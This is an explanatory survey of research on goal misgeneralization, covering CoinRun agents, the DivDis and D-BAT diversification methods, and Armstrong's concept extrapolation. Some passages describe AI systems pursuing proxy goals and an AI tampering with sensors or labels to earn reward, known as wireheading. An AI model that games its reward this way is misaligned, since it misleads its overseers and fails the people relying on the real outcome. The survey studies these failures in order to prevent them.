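# Training Several Reward Hypotheses and Extrapolating Concepts to Prevent Goal Misgeneralization

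## What is goal misgeneralization, and why does training data leave the goal open?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to teach. It can happen even when the designers reward the right thing, because two different goals can earn the same reward throughout training and lead to different behaviour only afterwards. One proposed defence is to train several models of the goal that all fit the training data, look for situations in which they disagree, and then either ask a person which model is right or have the system act cautiously. Researchers developed the early methods of this kind for image classification. Stuart Armstrong and the company Aligned AI have since developed a version for agents called concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where its familiar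 features no longer occur together.

The clearest cases of goal misgeneralization come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a simulated maze. The designer writes a rule that gives the agent a number, the reward, when it does what the designer wants. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions (in practice a neural network), to increase the total reward. The reward is the agent's only information about the designer's purpose. The designer's goal is the intended objective, and a different goal that earns the same reward in training is a proxy objective.

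Training rarely covers every situation an agent will meet later. Researchers call the difference between training and later situations a distribution shift. For example, a robot trained in simulation meets slightly different physics in a real factory.

### Failures of capability and failures of goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can go wrong after a distribution shift. Its skills may fail to carry over, as when the researchers changed the contrast of the images that a game-playing agent received. Or its skills may carry over but serve the wrong goal. An earlier version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Koch, Langosco and colleagues, called this second kind of failure "objective robustness failure".

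In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent crossed the obstacle course as well as before, but it followed the bot closely and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. The distinction matters for safety because incompetence mostly causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer towards very bad outcomes, and does more harm the more capable it is.

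An agent's goal cannot be observed directly, so Koch and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. An agent has failed in this way if it earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different objective. The word "appears" reflects Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. The agent need not represent the goal internally. In the revised paper, they formalize this by comparing how probable a stretch of behaviour is under a mixture of goal-directed policies and under a mixture of "devices" that merely respond to inputs. In a small grid world, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorized a route and got lost. They acknowledge that the computation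 quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, restate the idea in a form that suits the rest of this subject better. Let R be the intended reward and R′ some other reward function. Let E be the set of training environments and E′ the set of test environments, and write π(R) for a policy that maximizes R. An agent with policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is an R′ such that

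- in E: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)
- in E′: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) differs from π(R).

The agent behaves like a maximizer of R′ everywhere, but this coincides with maximizing R only in training. It is still competent outside training because its policy, π(R′), is good at maximizing R′.

Shah and colleagues widen the definition to any learning system, so it no longer depends on reinforcement learning, and add a condition. The system must still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that it could be tuned to perform the task well with little effort compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. In one of their 2022 examples, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then computed an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has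 no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering, which fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

Both teams describe a failure in which the agent misgeneralizes and scores poorly on a reward that was correct from the start. An agent that exploits a flawed reward, by contrast, scores highly on it.

### CoinRun

The standard test case is a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed positive one for taking the coin. A level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. A program generates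 each level from a number, so there are practically unlimited levels, and the game is easy enough that existing algorithms, with sufficient training, learn a near-optimal policy for all of them.

The coin's fixed position was harmless for the game's original purpose, but it means that "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every level.

Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random, reachable places. The agent generally ignored the coin as it dodged enemies, cleared obstacles and ran to the end of the level, picking it up only when it happened to bump into it. The team then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the training levels, and tested them all with the coin placed at random. They counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability,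 and reaching the end without the coin as a failure of goal. The share of goal failures fell as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins rose, and even 2 percent made a large difference.

The original agent had learned something stranger than "reach the end". Its network had two outputs, one that chose actions and one, the critic, that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actions had followed the critic's estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Training had therefore left open at least three goals (the coin, the wall and rightward movement). The critic's estimates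 fit the wall and the actions fit rightward movement, but the intended goal was the coin.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Their agent also ran to the end and typically ignored the coin. It earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which is good evidence that it collected coins only by accident. The team also varied how far from the end the coin could appear in training. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. In the team's *coinrun videos*, this agent goes for the coin, while the agent trained only with coins at the very end avoids the monsters, reaches the end and stays there with zero reward until time runs out.

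These results are encouraging because a small amount of variety was enough. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the ambiguity themselves. Shah and colleagues think the core difficulty with adding variety is that a designer would have to anticipate every relevant feature that happened to stay constant in training. In their example, a scheduling assistant trained before a pandemic learns to book restaurants, when its user wanted to meet friends wherever she preferred.

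### Why the data leave the goal open

The general problem is called underspecification, which means that several different solutions fit the training data equally well. Shah and colleagues describe it with two settings of a network's parameters that both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to reach some solutions rather than others.

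A toy example of theirs, with no neural network in it, makes this easy to check by hand. An assistant learns how Alice books flights. It assumes that she scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that reproduce her past choices. There are two choices on record, and in both Alice took the only nonstop flight. With c, s and n for the weights on cost, stops and night, her choices reduce to three conditions:

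- s ≤ 3c
- c + s ≤ n
- s ≤ c + n

Alice's real weights are c = −1, s = −5 and n = −3, so she dislikes paying more, stops and flying at night, and she dislikes stops most. These weights satisfy the conditions, but so do c = 1, s = −5 and n = 2, which describe someone who enjoys paying more and flying at night. An assistant that learns the second set of weights reproduces every recorded choice but then books the flight that Alice would like least.

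More records may not help. Suppose Alice supplied a thousand more choices in which one nonstop flight competed with one-stop flights at nearly the same price. Both sets of weights would pick the nonstop flight every time, but a single list of nonstop flights that differed only in price would distinguish them.

The same holds for rewards. If R and R′ give the same reward at every step, training changes the policy in the same way whichever one the designer had in mind. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy objective is also best for the intended one. Such levels "never offer a training signal" against pursuing the proxy, so adding more of them doesn't help. Results from CoinRun loosely support this. Shah and colleagues drew on about 100 million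 training levels, a thousand times as many as Koch and colleagues used, and with the coin at the end they got the same misgeneralization. The two studies also used different algorithms, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the extra levels evidently did not prevent the misgeneralization.

Misgeneralization is possible even if the two goals differ on some training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that training stops at some policy within ε of the best average. Let α be the fraction of training levels on which the two goals differ. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal can lose at most 1 on each of those levels, and so at most α on average. If α is no greater than ε, training can stop at this policy. This shows only that misgeneralization is possible, and the 2 percent result in CoinRun shows that training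 can pick up on rare levels. Still, Shah and colleagues observed something similar in a grid world where an agent collects apples and uses shields against monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present. Training included evidence that only apples give reward, but in longer episodes the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone.

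When several goals fit the training data, inductive bias determines which one the model learns. A common account is that this bias favors simplicity, so gradient training tends to settle on the easiest feature that fits the data. Armstrong and colleagues describe the AI as selecting the simplest goal compatible with what it has seen. Koch and colleagues hypothesize that simplicity also explains CoinRun, because "move as far right as possible" is a very simple rule to act on, whereas going for the coin requires finding it first. They add that a model is more likely to learn a proxy if it gives reward more often than the true reward or is easier to predict.

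It is hard to predict which features will be simple for a network, though. In another 2021 experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, so it followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape tended to drive behaviour more strongly than colour. A designer relying on simplicity bias would have to know in advance which feature a given network learns more easily, and these two fairly similar set-ups produced opposite results.

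Abdel Sadek and colleagues respond by changing the training levels. They use minimax regret, which steers training towards the levels where the agent falls furthest short. This depends on having such levels, with the correct reward attached, before deployment. Shah and colleagues mention another response, which is to represent all the functions that do well on the training data and defer to a human wherever they disagree. They warn that the result may be too timid if the system acts only on unanimous agreement, and that averaging over the functions makes the result depend heavily on how plausible each one seemed beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues claim to have made this kind of approach work in CoinRun with two reward hypotheses and a single bit of human feedback.

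Ordinary training gave the CoinRun agent a single policy, and nothing in its reward record showed that the goal might be the coin rather than the wall. Images from the altered levels, with the coin in mid-level and no reward attached, would have been easy to collect. Can a learner use such images to discover that its goal is ambiguous before it acts on the wrong one?

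## How can one training set yield several different hypotheses?

A learner can find out that its goal is ambiguous by keeping several models of it and making sure they differ. Image classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of rewards, but they can face the same problem as the CoinRun agent. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can label all the photographs correctly using either the animal or the background. The background is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to introduce DivDis, which trains one network to represent both solutions and then picks one with a little extra information.

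### Why an ordinary ensemble does not help

The usual way to get several models is to train an ensemble, which means training the same network several times from different random starting values and combining the predictions. This works well when the members make different mistakes. But simplicity bias affects every member in the same way, so if the background is easier to learn than the animal, they all learn the background. The results from the ten random seeds in the CoinRun experiment by Shah and colleagues hinted at this.

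Lee and colleagues measured the effect on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the standard version, about 95 percent of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on its usual background. They removed the other 240, so nothing in the training data showed that the bird, not the background, determines the label. They used worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and a network that uses only the background scores close to zero.

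An ensemble of two networks scored 34.8 percent. Using labels from the new situation to pick the better member raised this only to 36.0 percent, so neither member had learned much about the birds. An earlier method by Teney and colleagues, which pushes ensemble members to respond to different directions in the input, scored 33.4 percent.

### Several heads on one network

The idea behind DivDis starts from the set of all functions that do nearly as well as possible on the training distribution. If L(f) is the average error of a function f and ε is a small number, this near-optimal set is

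F^ε = { f : L(f) ≤ ε }.

The animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to this set, much as both weightings fitted Alice's choices in the flight-booking example. Testing on held-out photographs from the same source cannot tell them apart, because any two members of the set make almost the same predictions on those photographs.

This set is far too large to search. Lee and colleagues therefore use unlabelled photographs from the new situation and treat two functions as the same if they make the same predictions on all of them. If the functions in the set could differ on only ten of the photographs, at most 2^10 = 1,024 distinct functions would remain.

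The network itself has a shared body, which turns a photograph into a list of features, and several heads on top, each of which turns the features into a prediction. Lee and colleagues normally use two heads. Every training step uses one batch of labelled photographs and one batch of unlabelled ones, so it costs about twice as much as an ordinary step. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

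Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

- CE is cross-entropy on the labelled photographs, a standard penalty that grows as a head gives less probability to the correct label. It keeps every head in the near-optimal set.
- MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. It drives the heads apart.
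- KL measures how far the mix of labels that a head predicts on the unlabelled photographs, p(ŷᵢ), departs from an expected mix p(y), usually the one in the training set.

The last term, the KL term, is there because a head that predicts "cow" for every unlabelled photograph is useless, yet its mutual information with any other head is 0. If the expected mix is half cows and half camels, the KL term gives such a head a penalty of ln 2 = 0.693. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two extra terms. On the altered Waterbirds pictures, dropping the KL term lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4 to 77.5 percent. On four similarly altered sets of celebrity photographs, dropping it made little difference in two and lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points in the other two.

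### The cow and the camel

For two heads and two labels, mutual information is

MI = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled photographs for which one head predicts a and the other predicts b, and p(a) and p(b) are the separate shares. Suppose the heads are fully confident, and the unlabelled photographs fall into four equal groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. An animal head and a background head then produce each of the four pairs of predictions for a quarter of the photographs. Each head predicts "cow" half the time, and ½ × ½ = ¼, so every logarithm is ln 1 and the mutual information is 0.

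Two identical heads both predict cow for half of the photographs and both predict camel for the other half. Their mutual information is 2 × ½ × ln(½ ÷ ¼) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the highest possible value. Two heads that always disagree have the same mutual information, because either prediction determines the other.

| Unlabelled photographs | Pair of heads | Photographs on which they agree | Mutual information |
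|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal groups | Animal and background | 50% | 0 |
| Four equal groups | Identical | 100% | 0.693 |
| Four equal groups | Exactly opposite | 0% | 0.693 |
| 90% show the usual pairing | Animal and background | 90% | 0.368 |
| All show the swapped pairing | Animal and background | 0% | 0.693 |

DivDis penalizes dependence instead of simply rewarding disagreement because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a head and its exact opposite disagree about everything while relying on the same features. A method that rewarded disagreement alone could end up with such a pair and learn nothing new about the animals.

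The last two rows show the drawback of this choice. If 90 percent of the unlabelled photographs still show cows on grass and camels on sand, the two correct heads have a mutual information of 0.9 ln(0.45 ÷ 0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05 ÷ 0.25) = 0.368. The loss therefore pushes training away from the pair the designer wants. The heads can reduce this term below 0.368 only by mislabelling some ordinary cows and camels. The cross-entropy term opposes this, and the outcome depends on the size of λ₁.

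Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a simple task with labelled points on a plane. For about the first 100 training steps, both heads learned nearly the same dividing line and their mutual information rose. The lines then diverged until one head divided the points by horizontal position and the other by vertical position. With 20 heads, the lines covered the whole range that fitted the labelled points.

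### Choosing a head

The loss doesn't indicate which head is right, so identifying it requires more information. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to get it.

Active querying has a person label the unlabelled photographs on which the heads' predictions differ most, then keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, a label for a cow on grass wouldn't help choose between the animal head and the background head, because both make the same prediction. They make different predictions for a cow in the desert, so one such label is enough to choose between them.

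Random querying labels photographs picked by chance, so a person can do the labelling before the heads are trained, but it wastes labels on cases where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues prove that if the best of N heads has an error rate Δ lower than the next best, then 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ² random labels are enough to find it with probability at least 1 − δ. For two heads whose error rates differ by 0.4, and a 5 percent chance of failure, that comes to 55 labels.

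The remaining option uses no labels from the new situation. A person looks at heat maps that mark which part of a training image each head relied on, and chooses the head that attends to the right part. This should work for telling an animal from its background, since they occupy different regions of a photograph, but it would be less useful for telling an object's colour from its shape.

### What DivDis achieved

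On the Waterbirds pictures with complete correlation, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the ensemble. Much of this gain came from the unlabelled pictures. For these, Lee and colleagues used the original validation set, where half of the birds of each kind appear on each background, the favourable case in the first row of the table above.

They also compared how many labels from the new situation different methods need. DivDis did better with 4 labels than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added the labelled pictures to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. However, the comparison counts only labels, and unlike DivDis, neither alternative learned from the unlabelled pictures.

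Another test used images that each joined a handwritten digit from MNIST with a small photograph from CIFAR. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Ordinary training and two methods designed to resist spurious features did no better than guessing, at 50 percent, while DivDis reached over 75 percent. Finding the better head took one actively chosen label or about 32 randomly chosen ones. The heat maps also showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph.

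The experimenters planted the ambiguity in these tests. Camelyon17 is closer to real use. The task is to detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from hospitals that supplied no training labels. DivDis scored 90.4 percent, against 86.7 percent for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. DivDis trained on about 456,000 labelled and 600,000 unlabelled images, so the result is good evidence that the method works at scale. It is weaker evidence that the heads found two different medical features, because nobody knows exactly what distinguishes one hospital's images from another's.

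Chest X-rays contain a natural shortcut that doctors understand. In one collection, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, DivDis did only slightly better than ordinary training, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a sick patient above a healthy one) of 0.737 against 0.717.

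DivDis had its weakest result on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for JTT, a method that trains a network twice and gives more weight the second time to the examples it got wrong the first time. JTT's designers reached that figure by tuning it on data that recorded both hair colour and gender. When they tuned it on average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6 percent, while DivDis stayed at 55.0 percent.

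A likely reason for the gap is that standard CelebA is not fully ambiguous, since it contains some examples of the rare combinations that JTT can learn from. When Lee and colleagues removed such examples from four other pairs of CelebA attributes, DivDis did better than the alternatives on three. For recognizing an open mouth where lipstick was the spurious feature, it scored 85.6 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for the best alternative. For recognizing wavy hair where high cheekbones were the spurious feature, it scored 67.1 percent, which was lower than even ordinary training, at 71.9 percent.

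### Independence or disagreement

At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method, D-BAT, that does reward disagreement. It trains separate networks one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way and usually picks up the easy feature. The next must fit the same labels while disagreeing with it on the unlabelled data. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled image is

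−ln( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ),

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. If the first network is certain and the next gives 90 percent to the opposite class, the penalty is 0.105. If the next gives 90 percent to the same class, it is 2.303, and it grows without limit as agreement approaches certainty. Training in sequence also preserves the ordinary solution, which might be the right one. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained both networks at once on a toy problem, they lost it.

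Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure because it assigns no diversity to exactly opposite predictors. This objection is correct for the last row of the cow and camel table, where every unlabelled photograph shows a swapped pairing. The animal head and the background head should disagree on every photograph there, yet DivDis penalizes them as heavily as two identical heads. But each group tested this point on unlabelled data that suits its own method. Pagliardini and colleagues used only the combinations missing from training, whereas Lee and colleagues used all four combinations.

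D-BAT's results followed a similar pattern. On coloured digits, where colour and shape were equally good predictors in training, accuracy rose from 12.3 to 90.2 percent. On images that joined a digit to a photograph, it rose from 50.0 to 73.3 percent when the unlabelled images came from the test situation, but only to 58.0 percent when the photographs in the unlabelled images showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Gains on more natural data varied. On Camelyon17, accuracy rose from 80.3 to 93.1 percent, or to 88.8 percent when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images. On Office-Home, a collection of images of household objects, the gain was within the noise.

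Pagliardini and colleagues also acknowledge that badly chosen unlabelled data can add a new shortcut. For example, if all the unlabelled photographs of cows and camels were darker than the training ones, a second network could still use the background and reverse its prediction on dark photographs. It would fit every training label and disagree with the first network on every unlabelled photograph without learning anything about animals.

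### The unlabelled data have to match the method

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods while varying the unlabelled data. They describe that data by its spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the spurious feature and the true label agree. The ratio is 0.5 for the four equal groups of cows and camels, 0.9 when nine in ten photographs show the usual pairing, and 0 when all of them show the swapped one. In a simple two-dimensional problem, they proved that D-BAT finds the true rule at a ratio of 0, and that a version of DivDis that trains its heads in sequence finds it at 0.5. In experiments, the original DivDis also did best at 0.5.

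On joined digits and photographs, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from each method's best ratio, and adjusting the weight on the diversity term did not recover the loss. The effect was much smaller on a version of CelebA whose features were completely correlated in training. There, D-BAT scored 84.6 percent at a ratio of 0 and 82.8 at 0.5, while sequential DivDis scored 84.8 and 86.1. At a ratio of 1, their scores fell to 74.6 and 73.2 because the unlabelled photographs contained no examples that distinguished the features.

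A designer cannot calculate the spurious ratio directly, because it depends on the true labels, which the unlabelled data lack. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and mixing the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio. Either would require some idea of what the spurious feature is.

Work on related methods suggests similar limits. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) examines invariant learning, which looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training environments. If the spurious correlation does not vary distinguishably across these environments, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right features. Unlabelled examples from the new situation do not guarantee success either. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*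 (2026), most of the existing methods compared generalized poorly on tests with spurious features and few of these unlabelled examples, and some did worse than ordinary training.

### More heads do not replace a suitable network

It seems natural to respond to uncertainty about the right hypothesis by training more of them. Benoit and colleagues show why this offers no guarantee. For N unlabelled examples with two possible labels, there can be 2N − 1 hypotheses that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of the unlabelled examples, and are each right on at most half of them. A case with four photographs is small enough to check. Let the true labels be cow, cow, camel, camel, and write C for cow and M for camel. The seven labellings

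CCCC, MMMM, CMCM, MCMC, CMMC, MCCM and MMCC

agree with each other on at most two photographs, and none gets more than two right. A method could train all seven, count them as perfectly diverse and still have no head better than guessing.

In practice two heads often suffice, and Benoit and colleagues attribute this to the network's inductive bias, which narrows the choice of hypotheses. They measured how natural a labelling is for a network by training two copies on it from different starting values and checking how often the copies agreed on new images. On CIFAR photographs, the true labelling scored 0.83 and random labels scored 0.63. The hypotheses that D-BAT and DivDis found scored 0.82 and 0.81, but were right only 60.1 and 57.3 percent of the time. Diversification had found hypotheses that were easy for the network to learn but wrong.

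Adding more heads did not fix this. On the altered Waterbirds pictures, DivDis with the second-best of the ten networks tested scored 49.4 percent with two heads and 48.4 with five, while the best network scored 70.5 with two. Performance fell when the best network had 64 heads, apparently because averaging the penalty over so many pairs makes it hard to optimize. Too few heads can also be a problem, since Lee and colleagues had found that four heads did better than two on images with four separate predictive features. But a designer would have to know how many features there were to choose the number of heads on that basis.

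The pretrained network mattered much more. Both methods normally start from a network that has already learned to recognize objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Benoit and colleagues varied the type of network and how it was pretrained. They always counted the better DivDis head, as if a person had chosen it without error. Here are some of their results, in percent.

| Starting network | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
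|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The Waterbirds columns give worst-group accuracy with complete correlation, and the Office-Home columns give average accuracy. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two common image network designs. The starting network that did best on Office-Home did badly with DivDis on Waterbirds. DivDis with no pretraining fell far below the 50 percent expected from guessing on Waterbirds. On Office-Home, most of the difference between rows already appears under ordinary training, so the starting network contributes more than diversification does, and DivDis lowers accuracy in three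 of the four rows. *Unlabeled IS NOT Equal to No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* (2026) warns more generally that researchers can credit a method with abilities it inherited from pretraining.

The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept one set of labelled CIFAR photographs fixed and built two sets of unlabelled ones. With D-BAT, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2 percent on the first set and 55.4 on the second, while a ResNet-18 scored 56.7 and 77.0. They designed the sets to produce this reversal, so its size is weak evidence about ordinary data. But they conclude that a network that works best on one dataset may not work well on the next, and that a practitioner may have to search again each time. The best way to score the candidates would be with labels from the new situation, but those are missing.

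## What is concept extrapolation?

Diversification starts from a data set in which two features, such as an animal and its background, always occur together. Stuart Armstrong's idea, concept extrapolation, starts from the claim that nearly every human concept also groups features that tend to occur together. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer Armstrong co-wrote, that any concept outside mathematics is a label for a collection of correlated features, and that the label stops fitting when those features are no longer correlated.

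The main example is death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. An AI police officer trained on the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. People now generally define death as brain death, and they would have to revise the definition again if doctors learned to reconstruct brains.

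Armstrong calls this breakdown model splintering. The model is a world model, a system's picture of what exists and how it behaves. Its concepts can splinter because the world changes or because the system learns something new about the world. Concept extrapolation responds by extending the old concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

Physics has some clean examples, including one that Armstrong described in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. Physicists' concept of energy changed with relativity, but the old and new concepts are clearly continuous. Newton's physics gives the kinetic energy of a moving object as ½mv², while relativity gives it as (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). For an airliner, the two formulas differ by less than one part in a trillion. At nine-tenths of the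 speed of light, the newer formula gives a value 3.2 times as high. The new concept matches the old one in the situations that gave the old one its meaning.

Other concepts have several successors or none. The everyday idea of temperature split into a physical quantity and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics, although the Greek prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will fall still holds. Armstrong puts all such cases on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes so deep that nobody knows what the old concept should now refer to.

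### Why Armstrong puts it at the centre of alignment

Value extrapolation is the part of concept extrapolation that deals with goals, rewards and preferences. It matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values, because what a system pursues depends on the concepts that define its goal. Franklin and colleagues give the example of an AI rewarded for lowering the carbon dioxide level that sensors report. The readings track the level in the atmosphere until the AI finds a way to tamper with the sensors. After that, lowering the readings and lowering carbon dioxide are different goals, and the AI is rewarded for the wrong one. Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading.

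Armstrong's toy version uses photographs of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad", and an AI earns reward according to these labels. The AI then gains the ability to change the text, and unsmiling faces with "happy" on them start to appear. Its new ability means the text no longer always matches the expression. Armstrong wants the AI to notice this and produce both possible meanings of its reward.

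Armstrong connects concept extrapolation to what Nate Soares, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls the sharp left turn. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares uses the phrase for the point at which a system's capabilities begin to generalize widely while its alignment does not. Armstrong treats a gain in capability as an improvement of the world model. He expects the result to go "hideously wrong" if the model improves while the goal keeps its old, naive definition, but he thinks part of the alignment problem is solved if the goal changes along with the model. He adds that people want a safe and flourishing world, but nobody has defined "safe" or "flourishing" precisely enough to cover every future that a powerful AI could bring about.

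He thinks extrapolating human values could work or fail. In his view, human value has no true essence to discover, so no theory guarantees success, but there is also no fixed target that an AI is bound to miss. He argues that it can work because people have sometimes done it well. The phrase "all men are created equal" did not originally cover women's right to vote, but he sees a fairly straight line from it to the suffragettes. One could object that the people judging this a success already approve of the result.

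Armstrong's most optimistic conjecture concerns an AI trained on videos of happy people, which the usual fear says will fill the universe with such videos. He concedes that "make these videos" will always fit the training data best. But he thinks an AI with a good world model would rank "make actual people happy" not far below it, and well above hypotheses about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he strongly believes this but has not proven it. If he is right, designers could specify good outcomes only roughly and still get something close to them. If he is wrong, they would need much more training data.

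The conjecture matters to him because he thinks getting the right hypothesis onto the list is harder than choosing it. Once an AI is deciding whether its goal is happy humans or videos of happy humans, "most of the battle is already won", since a person can tell it which is right or it can act conservatively between the two. He calls asking a person a practical stopgap for current systems, one that would not work with an AI much smarter than its supervisors. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 survey of the field, Thomas and Eli doubt that the battle is mostly won even then, because having the correct goal on a list still leaves the problem of how to train a deep network to pursue it.

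### A formalism for changing world models

Armstrong has tried to express splintering mathematically. His basic object, a generalized model, has three parts:

- a set of features, each with its possible values, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas
- a set of environments in which the model applies
- a probability distribution that gives the likely values of some features when others are known.

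A splintering is a move from one such model to another, together with a translation between their features. For example, the ideal gas law predicts that one mole of any gas in a one-litre flask at 300 kelvin has a pressure of 24.9 bar. The van der Waals equation accounts for the type of gas and gives about 25.5 bar for helium and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. Translating from the newer model to the older one means dropping the type of gas, so one situation in the old model corresponds to several in the new one.

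Suppose an AI has the goal of putting one mole of gas in each flask, and its designers have always verified this by checking that the pressure is 24.9 bar. In the old model, "one mole" and "24.9 bar" are the same goal. In the new model, a flask of carbon dioxide at 24.9 bar holds more than one mole, so the AI has to decide which goal it was given.

The formalism also lets us compare the two distributions. If the new model, translated back, gives exactly the old predictions, it only adds detail. Usually the predictions differ slightly, which means the new model has also exposed errors in the old one. Armstrong suggests measuring the distance between the two distributions in typical environments.

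Armstrong doubts how useful this formalism is. He built it so that any change of world model, however strange, could be expressed in a common language, and he told Filan that he did not know whether it was more than a thinking tool. It is general enough to produce toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds easily and others in which it is hopeless, so it cannot settle which kind human values resemble. Armstrong considers that mostly a matter for experiment. He had also written, in *Generalised models as a category*, that he was "not fully sold on category theory", the branch of mathematics he used to describe the translations.

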